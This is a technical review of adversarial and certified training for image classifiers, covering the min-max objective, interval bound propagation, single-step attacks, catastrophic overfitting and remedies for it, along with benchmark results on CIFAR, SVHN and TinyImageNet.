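# Certified training and adversarial training: when a single-step attack is enough, and what it saves

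## The worst-case loss, and two ways to approximate it

Adversarial training and certified training both aim to make a neural network give the right output even after someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the altered image. Certified training computes an upper limit on the damage that any allowed change could do, and trains the network to lower that limit. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the leading certified methods combine the two. But a strong attack takes many passes through the network for every image at every training step, while the fastest takes one extra gradient computation. This raises the practical question of whether a training method that already bounds what any attack could do still needs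 a slow attack.

### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is almost indistinguishable from a natural one. To study such inputs, researchers fix a perturbation radius ε, the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The allowed images fill a box centred on the original, with one dimension per pixel value, which makes 3,072 dimensions for a colour image 32 pixels square.

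The standard statement of the training goal comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and δ for a perturbation with no entry larger than ε. L is the loss, which grows as the network's output gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The outer minimum is ordinary training applied to that worst-case loss. The formula is useful because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, including perturbations that only a future attack could find.

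Unfortunately the inner maximum is very hard to compute. The loss has many separate peaks inside the box, and climbing one of them reveals little about the height of the others. Most of the networks in question consist of linear layers with ReLUs between them, units that pass a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Fix which of the two each ReLU does, and the network becomes a linear function; whether any perturbation changes the answer is then a routine problem in linear programming. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their own test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, so a plain enumeration could run to about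 10⁹⁰ cases. (Their solver proved several properties anyway, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs.)

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a bad input and check it quickly, but they hadn't shown that some bad input is short enough to write down. Their encoding of true and false as real numbers also allowed solutions that matched no assignment of truth values. The original conclusion still holds, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it by showing that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from choosing the ReLU states.

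*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) notes that computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as exact verification. Training would need this value for every image at every step, so nobody attempts it. But NP-hardness describes the worst case over all networks. It may still be possible to train a network that is easy to verify, and certified training tries to do this.

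### One value below, one value above

In place of the worst-case loss, training uses one of two quantities that do have a known relation to it:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

The left inequality holds because the adversarial loss is the loss at one point in the box, the point the attack returns, so it cannot exceed the maximum loss over the box.

For each wrong class, a verifier computes an upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the box. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on these score differences and increases with each of them. Replacing the differences with their upper limits therefore gives a verified loss that is never below the worst-case loss, which proves the right-hand inequality. The most important verifier for training is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper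 limits for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Its verified loss is called the IBP loss.

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a network classifies images as cat or dog, and is given a photograph of a cat. Let d be the dog score minus the cat score, so the network is correct when d is negative. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + eᵈ), which is about 0.69 at a tie (d = 0).

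| | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Point the attack finds | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| True worst point in the box | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| Limit from the verifier | +2.0 | 2.13 |

The photograph is safe, since d stays negative even at the worst point, but the verifier cannot prove it because a limit of +2.0 does not rule out a wrong answer. If only the third row changed, to d = +0.5 and a loss of 0.97, the attack would still return −1.0. Anyone who relied on it would count the photograph as robust, although some perturbation turns the cat into a dog. An attack can therefore make a vulnerable photograph look robust, and a bound can fail to certify one that is robust. The second error does not require a contrived network. Mao, Müller and colleagues show a small network that is robust, with a true worst difference of −0.3, for which IBP gives a limit of +0.6.

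Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side of the chain, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall while the worst-case loss stays the same, because the weights may shift so that the attack no longer finds the bad points even though they still exist. The extreme case, in training with one-step attacks, is called catastrophic overfitting. How much a stronger attack misses is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps uphill on the loss and returns to the box after each one. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods rarely miss much higher peaks that are easy to reach. It cannot rule out an isolated peak that none of the runs came near, as Mądry and colleagues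 concede.

Certified training minimises the right-hand side. This is safe because the worst-case loss can't exceed its upper bound, but the bound is loose. In the example above, most of the 2.13 comes from that looseness and has little to do with any real danger to the photograph, yet training still changes the weights to reduce it. That constrains the network heavily and lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The leading methods compromise by mixing the two losses in various ways.

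The left inequality holds only if the attack stays inside the box, and some useful attacks do not. N-FGSM, a one-step attack, typically adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a step of size ε, and skips the return to the box, so it can end up as far as 3ε from the original. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) use N-FGSM in most of their experiments and acknowledge that it may leave the box. The loss at a point outside the box may exceed the worst-case loss, and even the verified loss, because the verifier's limits apply only inside the box. Training on this loss can still help, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

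### Test images, networks and measures of accuracy

Nearly all the evidence comes from five small-image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, with radii up to 12/255. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Work on certified training mostly uses radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while work on single-step attacks uses radii up to 24/255 on both CIFAR datasets. TinyImageNet has 64×64-pixel images and a usual radius of 1/255. Three networks recur in the experiments: CNN-7, a plain seven-layer convolutional network, usually with over 10 million parameters; CNN-5, a five-layer version; and PreActResNet18, a deeper residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers.

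All the bounds here are deterministic, so a certificate is a proof about the network itself. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, certifies a different classifier, which averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Its certificates hold with high probability.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robustness has two kinds of measure, one for each side of the chain.

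AutoAttack accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the suite in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because published robustness figures kept dropping sharply under better attacks. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error; and Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. If any of the four succeeds on an image, that image counts as misclassified.

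The variety of attacks matters, since one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the first version of PGD and 0.00% against the second. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. They offer the suite as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. An AutoAttack figure is therefore an upper estimate of true robustness, though a far better one than earlier attacks gave.

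Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network answers correctly under every allowed perturbation. When IBP alone supplies the proof, the figure is called IBP accuracy. A stricter test uses branch and bound, which works roughly as follows:

1. Compute a cheap limit over the whole box. If it shows that every wrong class stays below the right one, the proof is complete.
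2. Run an attack. If it finds a misclassified point, the image is not robust and the search ends.
3. Otherwise choose a ReLU that could be in either state, and split the problem in two: one case with the ReLU passing its input, one with it giving zero.
4. Bound each case separately, and keep splitting until every case has a proof, some case yields a counterexample, or time runs out.

Each split removes one source of slack, so the limits tighten as the number of cases grows. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how Reluplex fits the same scheme, since it also replaces a problem with two new ones, one for each state of a ReLU. With unlimited time the method would decide every image, but in practice researchers set a time limit and count an undecided image as uncertified.

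Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under any attack within the radius, because a proof that covers every point in the box also covers whatever point the attack returns. For the same network, test images and radius, the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

For adversarially trained networks, that interval can be very large. In the benchmark *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main certified methods under common conditions, with adversarially trained networks for comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a CNN-7 trained with PGD reached 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% AutoAttack accuracy. *CTBENCH* lists its certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, and a timeout is not evidence that an image is vulnerable.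 Most of the 72.41% may well be robust, but nobody can show it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues report a similar gap at 8/255, where a CNN-7 trained with ten-step PGD had 40.14% AutoAttack accuracy and 0.00% IBP accuracy. They did not report a branch-and-bound figure for that network, so the zero shows only that IBP is too crude to certify it.

The difference arises because adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds but does not directly tighten the verifier's bounds. Many ReLUs can still change state inside the box, and each one loosens the interval bounds and gives branch and bound another possible split. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues estimated that IBP training left about a third as many such ReLUs as EDAC, a strong adversarial-training method, did.

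By 2023, work on adversarial training and certified training had diverged so much on larger images that their best results are hard to compare. De Palma and colleagues cite 57.70% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. The best certified accuracy they cite is 9.54%, at the much easier radius of 1/255 and on a downscaled version of the dataset.

Training with a bound closes most of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. In CTBENCH, again on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a CNN-7 trained on a weighted sum of the adversarial and IBP losses had 67.69% accuracy under attack and 64.41% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three points. Compared with the PGD-trained network, its clean accuracy was nearly ten points lower, at 78.82%, and its accuracy under attack was almost five points lower.

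## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers keep trying to train robust networks with attacks that compute only one gradient. This training often works for many epochs and then fails abruptly because of the shape of the loss between the original image and the point the attack reaches.

### The update rules

In the rules below, g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, evaluated at the image z. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Clipping moves any entry of a perturbation outside [−ε, ε] to the nearest end of that range.

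- PGD-k starts from δ = 0 or from a random point in the box and repeats δ ← clip(δ + α · sign g(x + δ)) k times, with a step α smaller than ε.
- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one full step from the original image: δ = ε · sign g(x).
- RS-FGSM, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested in *Fast is better than free*, draws a random start η from the box and then steps and clips: δ = clip(η + α · sign g(x + η)), usually with α = 1.25ε.
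- N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Make Some Noise*, has stronger noise η and no clipping: δ = η + ε · sign g(x + η).

If the loss is linear inside the box, FGSM finds the exact worst case, because it moves every pixel as far as the radius allows in the direction that raises the loss. Counting the weight update, training takes two gradient computations per image with a one-step attack and eleven with PGD-10. However, how close the one-step attack gets to the worst case depends on the loss staying close to linear.

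### A loss curve that defeats a single step

Let t be the position on the line from the original image (t = 0) to the point FGSM reaches (t = 1), and suppose the extra loss at t is 4t(1 − t).

| t | Extra loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 |

FGSM computes a slope of 4 at the original image. A linear loss with that slope would rise by 4 at t = 1, so FGSM steps straight there, but the actual extra loss at that point is 0. PGD with steps of 0.25 recomputes the slope after each step. It moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5, where the slope is 0 and the extra loss peaks at 1. A network with this curve looks perfectly robust when tested with FGSM, although an attacker who moves each pixel half as far may well break it.

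Training can produce such a curve because FGSM training uses only one point on the line, t = 1. Suppose the loss starts out as a rising straight line. A weight update can lower the loss at t = 1 by flattening the whole line, which makes the network more robust, or by bending the far end down and leaving a hump in the middle. The training loss does not penalise the hump. Once the hump exists, the attack returns images that the network already classifies well, so training continues much as it would on unaltered images.

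In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 image of a dog during RS-FGSM training. After an update on the attacked image, the network still classified that image correctly, but it now misclassified a stretch of images on the line between it and the original. Further training widened the stretch. They then took the images that the network classified correctly at both ends of the line, tested 100 points on each line, and measured the share of images with an error somewhere in between. This share began to rise at epoch 22, exactly when accuracy against PGD-7 collapsed. The accuracy recovered when the share fell back to zero around epoch 45, then collapsed for good after epoch 72. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports the same pattern in networks trained with an oversized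 step of 14/255, where the loss peaked in the middle of the permitted range. The collapse came first in training on the images with the largest gradients.

### The collapse in practice

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
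|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Random start, step ε | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random start, step 2ε | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 |

FGSM training ends with good clean accuracy but no robustness, a failure that doesn't show up in clean accuracy or accuracy under FGSM. Stopping just before the collapse preserves some robustness, but the network is only half-trained and has 14 points less clean accuracy. A random start appears to solve the problem until the step size reaches 2ε, which is large enough to push every pixel to the edge of its range from any starting point.

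On the same accelerated schedule, PGD-7 training reached a robust accuracy 4.6 points higher than RS-FGSM. Wong and colleagues concluded that RS-FGSM is as effective as PGD training, but that holds only in comparison with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network under a weaker test.

Their explanation was that FGSM trains only on the corners of the box, where every pixel has moved by the full ε, while a random start adds points from the interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. The resulting network had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so corners alone are good enough if they are well chosen. They proposed instead that a random start helps because clipping then shortens the average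 perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At 8/255, RS-FGSM perturbations are on average about as long as FGSM perturbations with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, FGSM with that smaller step and no random start reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for RS-FGSM.

This account also has a counterexample. N-FGSM uses longer perturbations than FGSM, yet it avoids the collapse at radii where FGSM and RS-FGSM fail. Shortening the step is evidently not the only way to keep a one-step attack accurate.

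A random start alone delays catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that this is because random starts help a network recover when a collapse begins. In one of its experiments, FGSM training without random starts switched to PGD for a few batches at each collapse. The network stayed robust through several such episodes, while ordinary RS-FGSM training failed after about 15,000 batches.

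### Local linearity

The hump in the worked example shows that the loss is not linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this nonlinearity over the whole box with gradient alignment, which is the average cosine between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

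During FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack worked well until about epoch 23, and the average loss that PGD found was never more than 5% above the loss that FGSM found. Then, within one epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM at 10/255 to train a much smaller network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On an unaltered image, its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, and because each active ReLU adds its own term to the gradient, the gradient changed direction completely. The filter's weights had also grown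 far larger than those of the other three, so it dominated the output. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

This result shows that catastrophic overfitting can occur without depth or excess parameters, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters that caused it in deep networks. They also proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. This helps explain why FGSM training starts well, since the loss is close to linear at first and becomes curved only later.

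The loss becomes less linear at the same time as the collapse happens, so none of this proves that the lost linearity causes the collapse. Deliberately keeping the loss linear during training prevents the collapse, which is better evidence. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found, in experiments with a simple network, that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

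### Remedies up to 2024

De Jorge and colleagues treat noise as a change to the training image, separate from the attack. In RS-FGSM, the noise and the attack share one limit, ε. If the random start moves a pixel by +0.9ε and the gradient step adds 1.25ε, clipping cuts the total to ε, so the attack contributes only 0.1ε. Without clipping, the attack always takes its full step, and the noise can be as strong as needed. Larger steps need stronger noise. With noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Loss surfaces after N-FGSM training show no hump, but de Jorge and colleagues leave open exactly why noise has this effect.

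N-FGSM takes the same amount of compute as FGSM. The paper that introduced it reports no collapse at radii up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 or 12/255 on SVHN, although a few of the larger radii needed stronger noise or a smaller step. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later reported that N-FGSM collapsed above 18/255 on CIFAR-100 with 30 epochs of training. With 200 epochs, it collapsed starting at 18/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on SVHN.

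Kim and colleagues keep the direction of the one-step attack and search for the right distance:

1. Compute the usual step from a random start.
2. Divide it into c equal parts and classify the image at each division.
3. Train on the nearest point that the network misclassifies, or on the end point if it classifies them all correctly.

In the worked example, if an extra loss of 0.5 were enough to cause a wrong answer, the method with c = 4 would stop at t = 0.25 and train on the hump. The checks need only forward passes, and with three checks, training on CIFAR-10 took about a fifth longer than with RS-FGSM. At 8/255, the method trained for 200 epochs without collapsing and reached 32.3% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 0.0% for RS-FGSM and 39.4% for PGD-7. Kim and colleagues tested no other radius, and de Jorge and colleagues found that the method did not prevent the collapse in every setting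 they tried.

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM loss. In the worked example, the slopes at the two ends are 4 and −4, which point in opposite directions and would incur a heavy penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no collapse up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, and none in further runs at 24/255 and 32/255. The penalty is itself made of gradients, so training has to differentiate a gradient, and this double backpropagation makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM. GradAlign also needs a different penalty weight for each radius. De Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive weight for a wider network on SVHN from 6/255 upwards, where some or all of the runs gave nearly the same answer for every image.

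ELLE, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, penalises curvature without differentiating any gradients. For each image it works as follows:

1. Draw two random points a and b from the box, and a random point c on the line between them.
2. Compute the loss at all three.
3. Predict the loss at c by drawing a straight line between the losses at a and b.
4. Add the squared error of this prediction, times a weight λ, to the FGSM loss.

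In the worked example, a is at t = 0, b is at t = 1 and c is halfway between. The straight line predicts an extra loss of 0 at c, but the true value is 1, so the penalty before weighting is 1. The ELLE-A variant starts with λ = 0, raises λ to its maximum whenever the error is unusually large, and then lets it decay. This works because the loss bends suddenly at a collapse, so the penalty is not needed all the time.

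Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that ELLE lengthened training from 5.06 to 6.29 minutes, where GradAlign took 15.89. The three extra points also use more memory. They saw no collapse at radii up to 26/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or up to 12/255 on SVHN, including the 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Preventing the collapse did not close the gap to multi-step training, however. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, ELLE had 18.28% AutoAttack accuracy and PGD-10 had 24.77%. (Interval bounds can also prevent the collapse, by penalising what might happen anywhere in the box.)

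### What stands in 2026

The older results are hard to compare because each group used its own schedule and settings. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all for 100 epochs at 8/255. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs. The row for weight resets comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), which followed the same protocol.

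| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| Adaptive step (Kim and colleagues) | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 18.83 ± 0.73 | 11.94 ± 0.12 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
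| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| Weight resets (Pan) | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

FGSM does not score zero here because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on validation images, usually one from before the collapse. This hides many collapses, which makes ELLE's result on CIFAR-10 more striking. Its standard deviation of 25 points over three runs is about what two healthy runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. ELLE might do better with a penalty weight tuned to this schedule, but we can no longer say that it never collapses. N-FGSM matches GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and beats it on TinyImageNet without double backpropagation, so there is little reason to use GradAlign at this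 radius.

The adaptive step of Kim and colleagues fails in a different way. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with it had 51.46% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 38.33% under AutoAttack. That gap is 13 points, compared with about five for N-FGSM. Searching for misclassified points along one line evidently leaves the model vulnerable in much of the box.

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training, and LIET removes label information during training. Both come within a percentage point of multi-step training on all three datasets. The last row is the fair comparison because it uses weight averaging, as do the one-step methods in the benchmark. PGD without averaging reached 44.33% on CIFAR-10, and a one-step method may beat that figure because of the averaging.

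*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a remedy that needs less compute. The method uses the gradient to adjust the norm that shapes the attack step. It needs no noise and takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training, but it reached its best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, 49.62%, with a noisy start and an extra consistency term.

Recent explanations mostly build on the hump in accuracy as the attack's step size varies. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes and found that accuracy rose and fell as the step grew. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists attacks at the step size used in training but fails at others. To detect collapse early, they compare the gradient used by the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which the weight update computes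 anyway. In one run, this signal began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under FGSM.

Their training method, SORA, uses almost the same information to choose the step. It estimates v, the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, and sets the maximum step to α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap. In the worked example, v = −4/4 = −1, so if α₀ is the full step, the formula gives half the full step, which is exactly where the peak lies. In practice, v is a running average over batches, and each pixel's step is a random fraction of the maximum. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse on every dataset with one set of hyperparameters, but Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include it.

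Pan examines why training does not reverse catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the averaged weights stayed robust. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed level to within 7.5% along the whole path, but robustness fell by about three quarters. A loss this flat gives gradient descent almost no gradient to follow back to the robust weights.

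This is good evidence about the path, but Pan's account of how the weights come to move along it is weaker. Pan assumes that they drift at random, with no steady bias, but concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where these measurements were made. The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its best. Because the assumption fails for plain FGSM, the remedy does not work there, and Pan applies it to a stronger one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, but the reset was triggered in only one of them, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset was never triggered on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, so the gains there come from the underlying method.

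*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after a collapse, the network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss could equally be a cause or a consequence of the collapse.

N-FGSM is a sound default at 8/255, where several one-step methods nearly match multi-step training. The best comparison at larger radii is still the one by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, in which N-FGSM was less robust than PGD-10. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, N-FGSM had 20.59% AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255, compared with 24.77% for PGD-10, and 10.96% at 26/255, compared with 14.42%. With a wider network at 26/255, N-FGSM collapsed in at least one run and averaged 3.31%.

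## Interval bounds, and losses that combine them with an attack

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds on the network's output that hold at every point in the box, including any high-loss points that a one-step attack misses. In an untrained deep network, however, these bounds can be too loose to train on.

### The two rules of IBP

IBP represents each neuron's possible values as an interval with centre c and half-width r. At the input, the centres are the pixel values and every half-width is ε. IBP then updates c and r using one rule for affine layers and another for ReLUs.

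An affine layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. (A convolution is a special case.) The rule for its output is:

centre = Wc + b, half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The absolute values appear because an attacker can choose the direction of each change separately. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3, and both inputs have a half-width of 0.1. Raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 adds 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the output, which is the most any allowed change can add.

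A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the lower limit of its output is max(0, c − r) and the upper limit is max(0, c + r). The new centre is the midpoint of these limits, and the new half-width is half the distance between them.

In the last layer, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues merge the subtraction of class scores into the weights, so that IBP bounds each score difference directly. The whole calculation costs about as much as two passes through the network, one with W and one with |W|. (ForwAbs, a cheap penalty on the width, ignores the ReLUs and needs only the second pass.)

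Both rules are exact for a single neuron. The slack comes from treating neurons as independent when they are not. Take one input x between −1 and 1, and a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At most one of the two terms is positive at a time, so the sum equals |x| and lies in [0, 1]. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The first layer has weights 1 and −1. Both of its neurons get centre 0 and half-width 1, which is the interval [−1, 1].
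2. The ReLUs turn both intervals into [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5.
3. The last layer adds the two neurons, which gives centre 1 and half-width 1, or [0, 2].

An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. IBP cannot rule out that output, because after the second step it has only two separate intervals.

### Why the slack grows with depth

The same problem arises without any ReLUs. If a network consists of two linear layers W₁ and W₂, the true half-width of its output is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. An input can influence an output through many hidden neurons, some of which raise the output while others lower it. These effects partly cancel in the true half-width, but IBP adds their absolute values. With independent Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, the IBP half-width is on average about 0.8√n times the true one, or 18 times for 512 neurons, and further layers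 multiply the error.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured how much each layer widens the intervals. Most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the width by 10 to 100. ReLUs narrow the intervals, but in networks trained without IBP not nearly enough to offset this growth, so the width grows exponentially with depth.

The width also grows faster than the radius. In a trained network, more ReLUs are off than on. If a ReLU is firmly off, a small interval around its input gives an output of exactly zero, but a larger interval may reach above zero and give the output some width. Müller and colleagues proved that if negative centres are more common than positive ones, the average width after a ReLU layer grows faster than linearly with the width before it, so halving the radius more than halves the final width.

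De Palma, Durand and colleagues computed the average IBP loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 24/255 and got about 10⁴ for CNN-5, 9×10⁵ for CNN-7 and 2×10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18. A network that gives all ten classes equal scores has an ordinary loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. An IBP loss this large is almost equal to IBP's bound on the biggest score difference. If the growth were spread evenly over the layers, each layer would multiply the bound by roughly 6 to 8 in all three networks, so most of the difference in their losses comes from depth.

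### Starting with small bounds

Early IBP training dealt with this by raising the radius slowly. When the radius is near zero, the box is so small that the IBP loss is close to the ordinary loss, and the weights can adapt as the box grows. This works but takes a long time. One earlier method spent 900 of its 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 raising the radius.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, argued that the long schedule mostly makes up for a bad start. On average, a ReLU halves the width of its input if the inputs are symmetric about zero, because whatever it cuts from one interval it lets through in the mirror image. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore changes by a factor of

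(n/2) · E|W|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme, the factor is √n/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Standard schemes choose the weights so that ordinary signals keep a steady size. Positive and negative contributions to a signal partly cancel, so weights proportional to 1/√n are small enough. Widths never cancel, so they need weights proportional to 1/n. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, and the factor is exactly 1.

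Such small weights also weaken the ordinary signals, which may hurt training while the radius is still small. Shi and colleagues therefore add batch normalisation after every layer, which rescales each neuron's values to a stable mean and variance. They also add two penalties while the radius is growing:

- The tightness penalty for layer i is max(0, τ − w₀/wᵢ), where w₀ and wᵢ are the average widths at the input and at the layer, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, the penalty starts once the intervals are more than twice as wide as at the input.
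- The balance penalty applies when active neurons contribute far more or far less than inactive ones to the mean or variance of a layer. It is needed because IBP training favours neurons that are always off, as these have the tightest bounds. If too many neurons are off, the network loses capacity.

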